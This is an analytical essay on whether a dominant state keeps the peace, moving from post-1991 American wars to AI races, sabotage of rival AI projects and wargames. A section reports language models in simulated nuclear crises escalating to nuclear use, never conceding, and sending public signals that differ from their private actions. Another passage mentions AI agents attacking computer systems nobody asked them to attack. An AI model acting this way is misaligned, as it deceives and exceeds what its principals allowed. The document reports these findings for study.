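The claim that one dominant state prevents great-power war is partly true by definition, because such a war requires at least two great powers. A more useful test is whether the United States, Russia and China fought one another in this period, and they did not. Monteiro agrees with Wohlforth that dominance removes the contest for leadership, but disagrees about how it affects other states.

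### Why a dominant state may fight more often

Monteiro calls the other states major powers if they can deter the leader from attacking and minor powers if they can't. In 2011 the major powers were the other nuclear-armed states. They could safely accept American leadership because their survival did not depend on American goodwill.

A minor power on bad terms with the United States has no such safety. During the Cold War it could look to the Soviet Union for protection. Afterwards it had to protect itself, most likely by trying to build nuclear weapons. The United States had good reason to stop it, since a hostile government with nuclear weapons would have been almost impossible to coerce or remove. A minor power that gives in is certain to lose its chance of a deterrent, while one that refuses only risks a war. This is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described, because the United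 States cannot prove that it will leave a disarmed enemy alone.

The two arguments therefore concern different kinds of uncertainty. A huge lead makes it clearer who would win a war, but it also makes the leader's actions harder to predict, because no rival is strong enough to restrain it. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Saddam Hussein did not expect the United States to go to war over it, and American leaders were unsure at first whether they would. After Iraq's defeat, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore."

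The war over Kosovo in 1999 followed a similar course. Serbia's leaders misjudged how much violence NATO would tolerate, then counted on Russia to rescue them, but Russia eventually pressed them to accept NATO's terms.

### How much of the time was the United States at war?

Monteiro counts four American wars between 1990 and 2011: Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003. By that count, the United States was at war in 1991, 1999 and every year from 2001 to 2011, which matches his total of 13 years out of 22. The first two rows below are his figures, and the third is the length of each period divided by his number of wars.

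| | 1816–1945, several great powers | 1946–1989, two | 1990–2011, one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars per great power per year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| How often a war involved any great power | Every 4 years | Every 15 years | Every 5½ years |

The first two rows strongly support Monteiro, but the third does not. The United States was unusually warlike for a great power. But before 1945 there were about six great powers at a time, so the world had more wars involving a great power even though each one fought fairly rarely.

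The 59% figure has another weakness. In a review of the article, Wohlforth (2012) objected that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq soon became fights against insurgents, with the United States supporting recognised local governments. If we stop counting once such a government is in place, the United States was at war with another state in only four or five of the 22 years, or about 20%, which is close to the figures for earlier periods.

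Monteiro seems to have used the narrower rule for the Cold War. Korea (four calendar years), Vietnam (nine) and the Soviet invasion of Hungary (one) make up all 14 of his Cold War years, so he can't have included the Soviet Union's long fight against insurgents in Afghanistan. Adding it would raise the Cold War figure from 16% to 28%, still less than half the United States' 59%. The United States therefore spent more of its time fighting than the superpowers had, even if we include wars against insurgents throughout. The comparison with the years before 1945 is much less certain, because a consistent count would have to include Europe's many colonial wars.

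American troops stayed in Afghanistan until August 2021. By Monteiro's method, the United States was therefore at war in at least 23 of the 32 years from 1990 to 2021, a larger share than when he wrote.

Wohlforth conceded that he had said too little about minor powers and had assumed that the United States would choose to stay involved. But he called Monteiro's measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'" and maintained that the period since 1990 had been the most peaceful ever, measured by wars, deaths or an individual's risk of being killed. In 2012 that was a fair description of the world, though not of the United States. The two men could both be right, because a country can be at war for most of two decades while most of the world becomes safer.

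Wohlforth also doubted that unipolarity forced the United States to fight these wars, rather than merely permitting them. He thought American leaders might learn to avoid such wars, as they had tried to after Vietnam. Monteiro was less hopeful, arguing in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) that American dominance could last in a nuclear world but would probably bring frequent conflict.

### Did weak states arm themselves?

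North Korea is Monteiro's best example. During the 1990s it stopped short of an open break over its nuclear programme. Two weeks after the fall of Baghdad in 2003, its officials told the Americans that it had nuclear weapons. North Korea's leaders may well have wanted to avoid Saddam's fate. But the programme dated from the 1960s, when they had Soviet protection, so losing that protection may have speeded it up but did not start it. They also still had a defence treaty with China.

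Iran's nuclear programme also began during the Cold War and expanded as American forces settled in the region after 1991. Monteiro predicted in 2011 that the United States would probably oppose the programme and use force if necessary, and his forecast has held up well. American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, records a war between the United States and Iran in 2026.

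Many other states did the opposite of what he would expect. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory in the 1990s, and Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003. Most weak states found it safer or easier to accept American leadership, as Wohlforth had predicted. Their governments may since have concluded that disarming was a mistake, because NATO air strikes helped to overthrow Libya's leader in 2011 and Russia invaded Ukraine.

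More broadly, Wohlforth argued that if weak states armed because they had no protector, we need to know how much safer they were when protectors were available. Great powers have often abandoned small allies, and during the Cold War their help made some regional wars longer and deadlier. Monteiro acknowledged that protectors' guarantees were often unreliable, but he did not test his argument in the natural way, by comparing similar weak states with and without a protector.

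### What happened to the number of conflicts

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program tracks fighting that involves at least one government and kills at least 25 people in a year, and calls it a war if at least 1,000 die in battle. The figures below come from reports published soon after each date, so later revisions may differ slightly.

| Date | Active conflicts | Conflicts between states |
|---|---|---|
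| Early 1990s (peak) | More than 50 | 7 in the whole of 1989–99 |
| 1999 | 37 | 2 |
| 2002 | 31 | 1 |
| 2009 | 36 | 0 |
| 2025 | 65 | 8 |

There were five wars in 2002, the fewest since at least 1989 (Sollenberg and Wallensteen 2000, *Armed Conflict, 1989-99*; Eriksson, Wallensteen and Sollenberg 2003, *Armed Conflict, 1989-2002*). Harbom and Wallensteen (2010), in *Armed Conflicts, 1946-2009*, found six wars in 2009, compared with 12 to 16 a year in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and no fighting between states from 2004 to 2007.

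This early record is consistent with Wohlforth's argument. The number of conflicts was high just after the Soviet collapse, which set off several of them, and then fell while American dominance was clearest. Almost all the remaining fighting was within states, and none of the theories of great-power order set out to explain such fighting.

By contrast, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) release reports more conflicts in 2025, and more conflicts between states, than in any year since its records began in 1946. Thirteen of the conflicts were wars, the most since 1992, and organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people. Rustad calculates that battles killed more people in the last five years than in the previous twenty. If the unipolar period is still going on, Wohlforth's description of it as the most peaceful ever is now harder to defend.

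The American share of world military spending had fallen to about 37% by 2024, roughly three times China's. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett 2026) reports that the Uppsala researchers think the record for 2025 supports those who see an end to the "Pax Americana", the peace under American leadership. If they are right, the rise in conflict would be evidence that a dominant state keeps the peace, since order weakened as the leading state did.

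This is plausible, but the counts alone can't establish it. Therese Pettersson, one of the researchers, told Bartlett that the increase began well before the current American government and that no single policy could explain it. Several of the conflicts in 2025, such as those between India and Pakistan and between Thailand and Cambodia, came from old border disputes. The United States was also a participant, since the eight conflicts include its campaign with Britain against the Houthis, the movement that controls Yemen's capital.

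The number of conflicts between states in a single year also depends on definitions. For 2025, SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* counts six and Uppsala counts eight. But both show the number doubling in a year, so the increase is probably real even if its exact size is uncertain.

### Other reasons the great powers stopped fighting

The great powers have been at peace for much longer than the world has been unipolar. Lemke could fit both the Cold War peace and the peace that followed into power transition theory, because the United States was far ahead in output from 1945. But nuclear weapons, which also date from 1945, and the later spread of democracy and trade among America's allies could also explain the peace. Three relationships that might have led to war, but did not, help to distinguish between these explanations.

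| Relationship | Both had nuclear weapons | Both were democracies | They traded heavily | The United States was far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1949–1991 | Yes | No | No | In output, not in armed force |
| France and West Germany after 1955 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, of both |
| United States and China since 1991 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but by less each decade |

Democracy can explain only the peace between France and West Germany. Even in that case, American power contributed, because the United States had occupied part of Germany and helped make it democratic. Monteiro adds that if democracies choose their wars carefully and fight short ones, the United States should have spent less time at war than earlier great powers.

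Trade could explain peace in two of the three cases, but the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war while trading very little. Trade was also growing before the First World War began in 1914, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though it was selling large amounts of gas to Europe. Governments risk losing trade when they go to war, but leaders have often accepted that loss.

Nuclear weapons are the best explanation for peace between the United States and its main rivals, but they do not prevent all fighting between states that have them. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, and they fought again in 2025, although India's economy is many times larger than Pakistan's. The fighting stayed limited both times. American pressure also helped in 1999, when Pakistan withdrew after President Clinton demanded it. Monteiro noted that the Kargil fighting began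 while the United States was busy in Kosovo, but Pakistani officers had planned the operation years before, so the timing may be a coincidence.

American dominance probably explains more of the peace among America's allies. France did not need nuclear weapons to feel safe from West Germany while American troops were stationed there. The same is true of Japan and South Korea, which have a bitter history and no defence treaty with each other, but both rely on the United States.

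Nuclear weapons also help to explain why American dominance frightened Russia and China less than Waltz expected. With these weapons, neither country needed to match the United States to survive. Monteiro's theory depends on this, and he accepted that it would no longer apply if the dominant state could destroy every other nuclear force in a first strike. That state might then control how all others behaved abroad, and Monteiro thought the result would be a hierarchy instead of an anarchy with one strong member.

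### Peace among the strong, safety for the weak

When one state dominates, the great powers can be at peace while the safety of weaker states depends heavily on their relations with the dominant state. Korea accepted China's leadership and got Chinese help against Japan, while the Zunghars resisted and China destroyed them. The United States used its power to restore Kuwait's independence in 1991, and later to overthrow the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq.

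Weak states that are neither allies nor enemies of the dominant state may be the most exposed to their neighbours. Wohlforth thought his original argument applied less well to quarrels between a secondary power and a weaker state without close ties to the United States. Russia attacked Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, but it has not invaded the Baltic states, which joined NATO in 2004. Ukraine also mattered more to Russia than the Baltic states did, so NATO membership may not be the whole explanation.

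Monteiro thought the leader could not solve this by withdrawing. If it withdrew completely, it would fight fewer wars, but regional powers would compete and some weak states would lose their protection. If it withdrew only partly, its enemies would still fear an attack and its allies could no longer be sure of help. The United States has not withdrawn completely since the Cold War, so his prediction about complete withdrawal remains untested.

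A friendly dominant power helps a small state much less than a commitment from that power to defend it. Denmark in 1864 and Ukraine in 2022 both had the sympathy of the world's leading naval power, but neither had a treaty that obliged that power to fight for it.

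## Whether seeking AI dominance would provoke a war

The United States became the only great power in 1991 because its main rival collapsed, so no government had to decide whether to stop it. A state that sought the same position through AI would have nuclear-armed rivals that could see its progress and try to stop it. Most writers on the subject have in mind either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all of it.

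### If the leader pulls further ahead

Organski's theory suggests that seeking AI dominance would probably not provoke a war if the state that gains most from AI is already the strongest. Suppose a rival has 80% of the leader's strength, and AI lets the leader grow by 30% a year while the rival grows by 10%. The rival falls to half of the leader's strength in under three years and to about 35% in five. The rival does not overtake the leader, and a war to change the international rules looks less winnable every year.

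Bargaining theorists worry about the same numbers because the rival will never be in a better position to fight than it is now, and it cannot hold the leader to good terms later. But falling behind is not enough to make an attack sensible. If each side's chance of winning matched its share of their combined strength, the rival would start with a 44% chance. With the prize and costs from the earlier preventive-war example, it would expect to lose more by fighting than it gained, however bad its peacetime prospects.

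A rival has a much stronger motive for war if its leaders expect AI to give the leading state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position. Governments can accept a smaller share of world output, as those of Britain, France and Japan have, but they may take large risks to avoid a future in which they could not refuse any demand. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether such an advantage is possible, and even more on whether governments believe it is.

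### If a challenger catches up

AI could instead help the weaker state. If a challenger starts at half the leader's strength and grows by 30% a year while the leader grows by 10%, it reaches 80% of the leader's strength after 2.8 years, draws level after 4.1 and reaches 120% after 5.2. It spends about 2.4 years in the dangerous range between 80% and 120%, compared with more than ten in the earlier example with slower growth.

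The danger comes sooner and passes more quickly, which leaves less time for an accident but also less time to adjust. A period of 2.4 years is shorter than an American presidential term and probably too short to negotiate new rules or build many warships.

Copying could keep the two states near parity for much longer. If the leader adopted the challenger's methods after three years and both then grew by 30%, the challenger would stay at about 83% of the leader's strength. On Organski and Kugler's evidence, parity is less dangerous when the challenger does not overtake the leader.

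No large economy has sustained growth of 30% a year, and perhaps none will. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat very fast growth as a serious possibility but report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy.

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a paper posted on the American Political Science Association's preprint site, argues that Organski's theory is well suited to studying AI. Other scholars tend to treat AI as a separate capability or as a matter for one sector. Power transition theorists already explain a country's power by its population, economy and political capacity, and AI could change all three.

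AI could change the importance of population more than that of any other source of national power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country's power will depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. In Organski's theory, a small country can't become a challenger because it has too few workers. But with enough chips and electricity, a country of 50 million people might produce as much as a far larger one.

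Political capacity may matter more than before. In a 2025 collection of essays on AGI hosted online by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, James Fearon points out that building even a brilliantly designed weapon still takes factories, budgets and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. He suspects that the most important military gains will go to whichever country can use AI to reorganise its defence industry, and that ability probably depends more on the country's government and society than on its AI.

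The preprint discusses this pairing conceptually and does not estimate how quickly AI will shift power. Organski's second condition for war, dissatisfaction, also still applies with AI. American leaders would probably be much less alarmed if Japan surged ahead through AI than if China did.

### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue opponents while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy their critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove opponents' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. AI might make this possible by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence work. They compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing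 the Aztecs, because superintelligence could speed up all later military invention.

Fearon doubts that AI will bring a strategic monopoly. Nuclear weapons allow a country to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so the size of that army matters much less than it used to. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

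A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same time, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Suppose the defender has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99.9% chance for each weapon, at least one would survive nearly a fifth of the time, and one may be enough to destroy a city.

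However, the chances might not be independent. A cyberattack on the command system could disable many weapons at once, which is one reason people worry about AI in particular. Fearon answers that governments can isolate command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. The damage would also be temporary unless the attacker used the time to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Fearon thinks perfect missile defence would be even harder. A country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory or deliver them with underwater drones. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon notes that if AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the great powers could still keep missile submarines in large lakes. AI may also be better at hiding weapons than at finding them. Lonergan (2025),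 in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could add to the fog of war and so help to preserve deterrence.

An advantage in conventional war is more likely, but Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects it to be smaller than many people think. Even a perfect strategist will often lose to an opponent who acts unpredictably. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception that the Allies might have seen through in time to cut off the attacking army. An AI might find the best plan available, but that plan would still be a gamble. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting. Weisiger adds that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and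 Iraq.

Rendall and colleagues think Fearon dismisses superintelligence too easily. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, without being improbable. They are right about this, but the same uncertainty should discourage an attacker. A leader who ordered a disarming strike would have to trust a machine's estimate that no city would be lost, in an operation nobody had ever carried out.

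Fearon's argument is weakest on timing. Countermeasures such as new submarines and isolated command systems can take years to build. If AI improved very quickly, an attacker might have an opening before the defender adapted. Fearon accepts that such delays could matter in a conventional war, for example if China used better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An AI lead would probably help a great deal against countries without nuclear weapons and much less against those that have them.

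### Would a rival attack to stop it?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any bid for an AI monopoly, because the winner could threaten their survival or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The available methods of sabotage range from secretly degrading a model's training to bombing data centres.

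There are precedents in early nuclear history for considering a preventive attack on a rival. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so these cases show that the temptation is real but that governments can resist it.

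Whether a government should attack a rival's AI project depends partly on how likely it thinks the project is to end its independence. Suppose it values its independence at 100 and puts that chance at 20%. Bombing the data centres would have a 50% chance of stopping the project, so the attack would be worth 10. If the attack also carried a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, valued as a loss of 300, the expected loss would be 15, and the government should not attack. If the government put the chance of losing its independence at 40% instead, the attack would be worth 20 and would look sensible.

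Covert sabotage becomes tempting at a much lower level of fear. If a cyberattack had a 20% chance of stopping the project and a 0.5% chance of leading to nuclear war, its expected benefit would be 4 and its expected harm 1.5, even for a government with the more relaxed belief. This may be why the least dramatic attacks are the most plausible.

Most of the criticism concerns open attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, whose author works with researchers at the American research organisation RAND, argues that the threat behind the scheme isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The paper also argues that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

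Lonergan also thinks it is harder to deter a state from developing advanced AI than from using it in a particular way. A state making a threat has to specify what the other side must not do, and nobody can yet say what the forbidden system would look like. Private companies also do much of the work, and their goals may differ from their governments'. She accepts that threats against power supplies, data centres or access to chips might still influence a government.

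These objections apply less to covert sabotage, because a government can carry it out without announcing a threshold or destroying every target. But sabotage that nobody knows about can't deter anyone, and one cyberattack may delay a project by only a few months. Rivals might therefore keep sabotaging each other's projects without reaching the stable standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for.

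RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion with a prisoner's dilemma. If the United States and China leave each other's AI projects alone, each scores 4. If only one sabotages the other, it scores 5 and the victim scores 1. If both do, each scores 2. Sabotage scores higher whatever the other side does, so both end up with 2 instead of 4. The paper finds that superweapons, repeated rounds and the chance to strike first all make the competition worse.

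But the result depends on the payoffs. In the example, suppose sabotaging a peaceful rival brings only 3, because the rival finds out and imposes sanctions. Mutual restraint is then stable, since neither side gains by breaking it. Each government still has to trust the other to hold back, because a government that holds back alone gets only 1.

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to AGI in three scenarios. They judge that war is unlikely, but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

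If they are right, the leading state may be more dangerous than the one left behind. This fits Copeland's view that preventive wars come from states that are superior but expect to lose their lead, and it weakens the reassurance Organski's theory seemed to offer. The only state with AGI could be further ahead than any power in history and still fear that its lead would last only a year. An important counterexample is the American nuclear monopoly, which ended peacefully in 1949.

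The state that is behind may have good reasons to wait. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller of RAND notes that leaders who want to attack will start a war only if they also decide that an attack would serve their goals despite the risks. China might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the hardest research and then copying it with the help of espionage, and bombing those companies would destroy what it hoped to copy.

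Rendall and colleagues think seeking AI dominance could provoke a war, though they also see reasons it might not. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage may not work, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be most likely if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better successors.

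Their point about science fiction looks less reassuring now that leaders have begun to talk about AI as a contest with a single winner. The same paper quotes President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He may not mean it literally, but Chinese officials have to consider that he might.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, infers from RAND's work that if belief in powerful AI makes war more likely, people who persuade governments to take AI seriously could increase the danger. Keeping officials uninformed would also be risky, because a government that learned late and suddenly of its rival's lead might panic.

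The best way for a state to make itself safer also depends on which theory is right. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to disable each other's projects, and they propose placing data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, so that the country can avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes. These aims partly conflict. Rivals have less reason to sabotage a project that can survive the attempt, but they are also less able to protect themselves if that project is a bid for dominance. A government could reasonably want to build resilience and also promise restraint in how it would use its lead, but that promise would be hard to believe.

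AI projects are probably more likely to be attacked during a war over Taiwan than in a surprise attack. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Mueller adds that either side might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, even if AI had not caused the war.

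### How far behind is China?

The United States leads in developing the most advanced AI models, according to Mueller, but its lead may be hard to keep. In the same collection, Miles Brundage expected other states to stay close behind by default, because the leading companies were far from ready to stop sophisticated state hackers from stealing their work.

Brundage thought the main limit on these states would be their computing power for adapting and running AI. A country that stole a powerful model but had few chips could not run many copies of it. When he wrote in 2025, American companies such as Nvidia, with partners in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, produced most of the world's advanced AI hardware, though he thought China might later make more of its own.

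A country could stay only a few months behind the leader in AI and still fall short of parity. If the useful output of AI doubled every year, a country three months behind would have 84% of the leader's output, just above the usual 80% threshold for parity. If it doubled every three months, the same country would have only 50%. If AI progress sped up, a rival could therefore fall further behind in power even if its delay stayed the same.

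If China can keep up by copying, it has less reason to race or to attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. They note that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports.

Both governments may misjudge the gap between their AI capabilities, because they cannot tell from public models what a laboratory has yet to release. A small lead could also grow quickly if one side's AI began to speed up its own development.

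### Why AI strength is hard to measure

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, points out that the important advances in AI lie in data, private code and computer clusters. Computing power is the easiest of these to observe, because large data centres need a lot of specialised chips and electricity. Brundage explains that even an exact count of chips would not be enough, because a country may operate a data centre on another's territory, outsiders can't easily tell whether a centre is serving customers or designing weapons, and a better algorithm can get more out of the same chips.

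Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI as imprecise and often wrong, and expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. Both sides could then expect to win, which is the kind of disagreement that Blainey thought caused most wars.

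A government may also be unable to correct its rival's mistake. Lonergan notes that states have reasons to keep their AI capabilities secret, which makes it hard to show their strength. If a country demonstrated how it could break into an enemy's network, the enemy could fix the weakness. Fearon described this problem in 1995, but AI probably makes it worse because software can lose its value as soon as the other side understands it.

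Kreps concludes that the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She would therefore prefer faster progress that rivals can observe, with published tests and some openness about computing power. AGI might then help leaders predict how the other side would react in a crisis. Her argument depends more on openness than on speed, and she accepts that a government hoping for a temporary advantage may refuse to be open. She assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade. That would leave much less time to agree on what to disclose.

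Uncertainty can also discourage an attack. Fearon suggests that if each side suspects the other has penetrated its systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work. Doubts about their own forces make leaders cautious, but not knowing how soon a rival will gain a decisive lead may make them attack sooner.

### What people do in games about AI

No state has yet tried to seize dominance through AI, so researchers have used games to study the question. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play governments and technology companies. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and the game's developers said their concern about this had grown over time. The game is partly meant to teach players about catastrophic risks, which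 may encourage them to expect a catastrophe, and players do not suffer the consequences of a war.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is modest evidence that beliefs about a decisive advantage affect what people recommend, whether or not the advantage is real.

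### What language models do in nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. One state had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader willing to take risks. The seven scenarios included a power transition, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

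On each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words so that the models had to work out which were more extreme. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the affected side was informed.

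Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents worsened choices that were already extreme. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

In one power-transition game, Claude played the leading state against a rising GPT-5.2. On turn 40 it signalled nuclear posturing but actually threatened a strategic nuclear strike. It explained: "As the declining hegemon, accepting their territorial gains would trigger cascade effects globally." This reasoning closely resembles that of the leaders in Gilpin's and Copeland's theories, but fear of decline can't be the main reason the models refused to make concessions, because they refused in every scenario.

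The effect of deadlines may be more relevant to preventive war. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it won six of eight, and its median peak on the 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. A state that expects a rival to soon gain a decisive advantage faces something like a deadline, because waiting means accepting defeat. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

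The models had almost certainly been trained on books and articles about power transitions, deterrence and the Cuban missile crisis. When a model's output sounds like a declining hegemon's reasoning, it may be repeating what scholars say such a state would do. A match with Copeland's or Organski's theory is therefore not independent evidence that the theory is right. A better test would keep the balance of forces the same but remove words such as "rising" and "hegemon". If the models then behaved differently, that would show that the labels had affected their earlier output.

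The games are also a poor guide to how human leaders would act. Payne cites work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. They also found that small changes in the scenario's framing strongly affected the models' choices. A model that has learned to win a game may have no reason to hold back comparable to that of human players, who can imagine losing their own cities.

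The results are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. According to Payne, defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI could support decisions in a crisis. A leader who fears falling behind would get bad advice from a model that was trained on a great deal of writing about why declining powers fight and never suggests a concession.

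## Whether a state dominant through AI would keep the peace

If one state gained a decisive lead through AI without first provoking a war, no other state could hope to win a contest for leadership, so a dissatisfied government would gain nothing by starting one. The result of any fight would also be obvious beforehand, which should remove the disagreements about relative strength that Blainey blamed for most wars. Wohlforth made this case for American dominance in the 1990s, and it would be stronger for a state that no rival could deter.

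The leader could also supply public goods, including some that barely existed in Kindleberger's day. If its AI found and repaired flaws in widely used software, everyone who ran that software would be safer, whether or not their government had paid. The leader could also share research on keeping AI under control. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that learned how to prevent this would have good reason to tell the others. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

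### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a well-known version of this hope in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour peace or democracy by itself. He therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead, even a temporary one, by securing chip supplies, developing AI quickly and keeping key equipment from adversaries.

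The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its opponents would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same offer. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

In Organski's terms, this plan would combine preponderance with satisfaction by offering benefits to states that join the coalition. But the offer attracts members only because the coalition can withhold those benefits from everyone else. Chips and early access to new medicines are therefore not public goods in Kindleberger's sense, and a government that the coalition shuts out has a new grievance. The year 1991 is also a questionable model for lasting peace, since the United States spent much of the next two decades at war with weaker states.

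Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) described the coalition in more detail. Members would keep full authority over their own affairs, defend one another, share chips and reject AI-powered repression. They would still deny the supply chain to adversaries. Amodei thought a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

By September, Amodei had changed his emphasis, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate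 with authoritarian ones.

The 2024 plan relied on rivals' weakness for safety, but the last step of the new plan requires their cooperation. Amodei also wrote that the United States could take part in coordinated pacing without losing its lead. China may be hard to persuade on these terms, because a country that slows down while it is behind may stay behind. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he doubts a temporary halt among the major powers would last and prefers broader measures such as regulation and chip controls.

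Amodei's critics disagree about what is wrong with his plan. Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the coalition strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of its ethics. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but largely leaves out the institutional lesson of the nuclear age. This is a fair criticism of the June essay, since the United States signed its main arms-control treaties with its chief rival, but the September essay partly answers it. Leavy (2026), by contrast, argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that slowing down would give up the lead.

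### A leader that needs fewer people

Organski's dominant power could not run the world alone. It relied on other great powers that were content with the rules, and it had to keep them content or risk losing them to the challenger. Suppose the dominant power has a strength of 40, its allies together have 25, and the challenger has 35. The dominant power's side is ahead by 65 to 35, but it would be behind by 40 to 60 if the allies changed sides.

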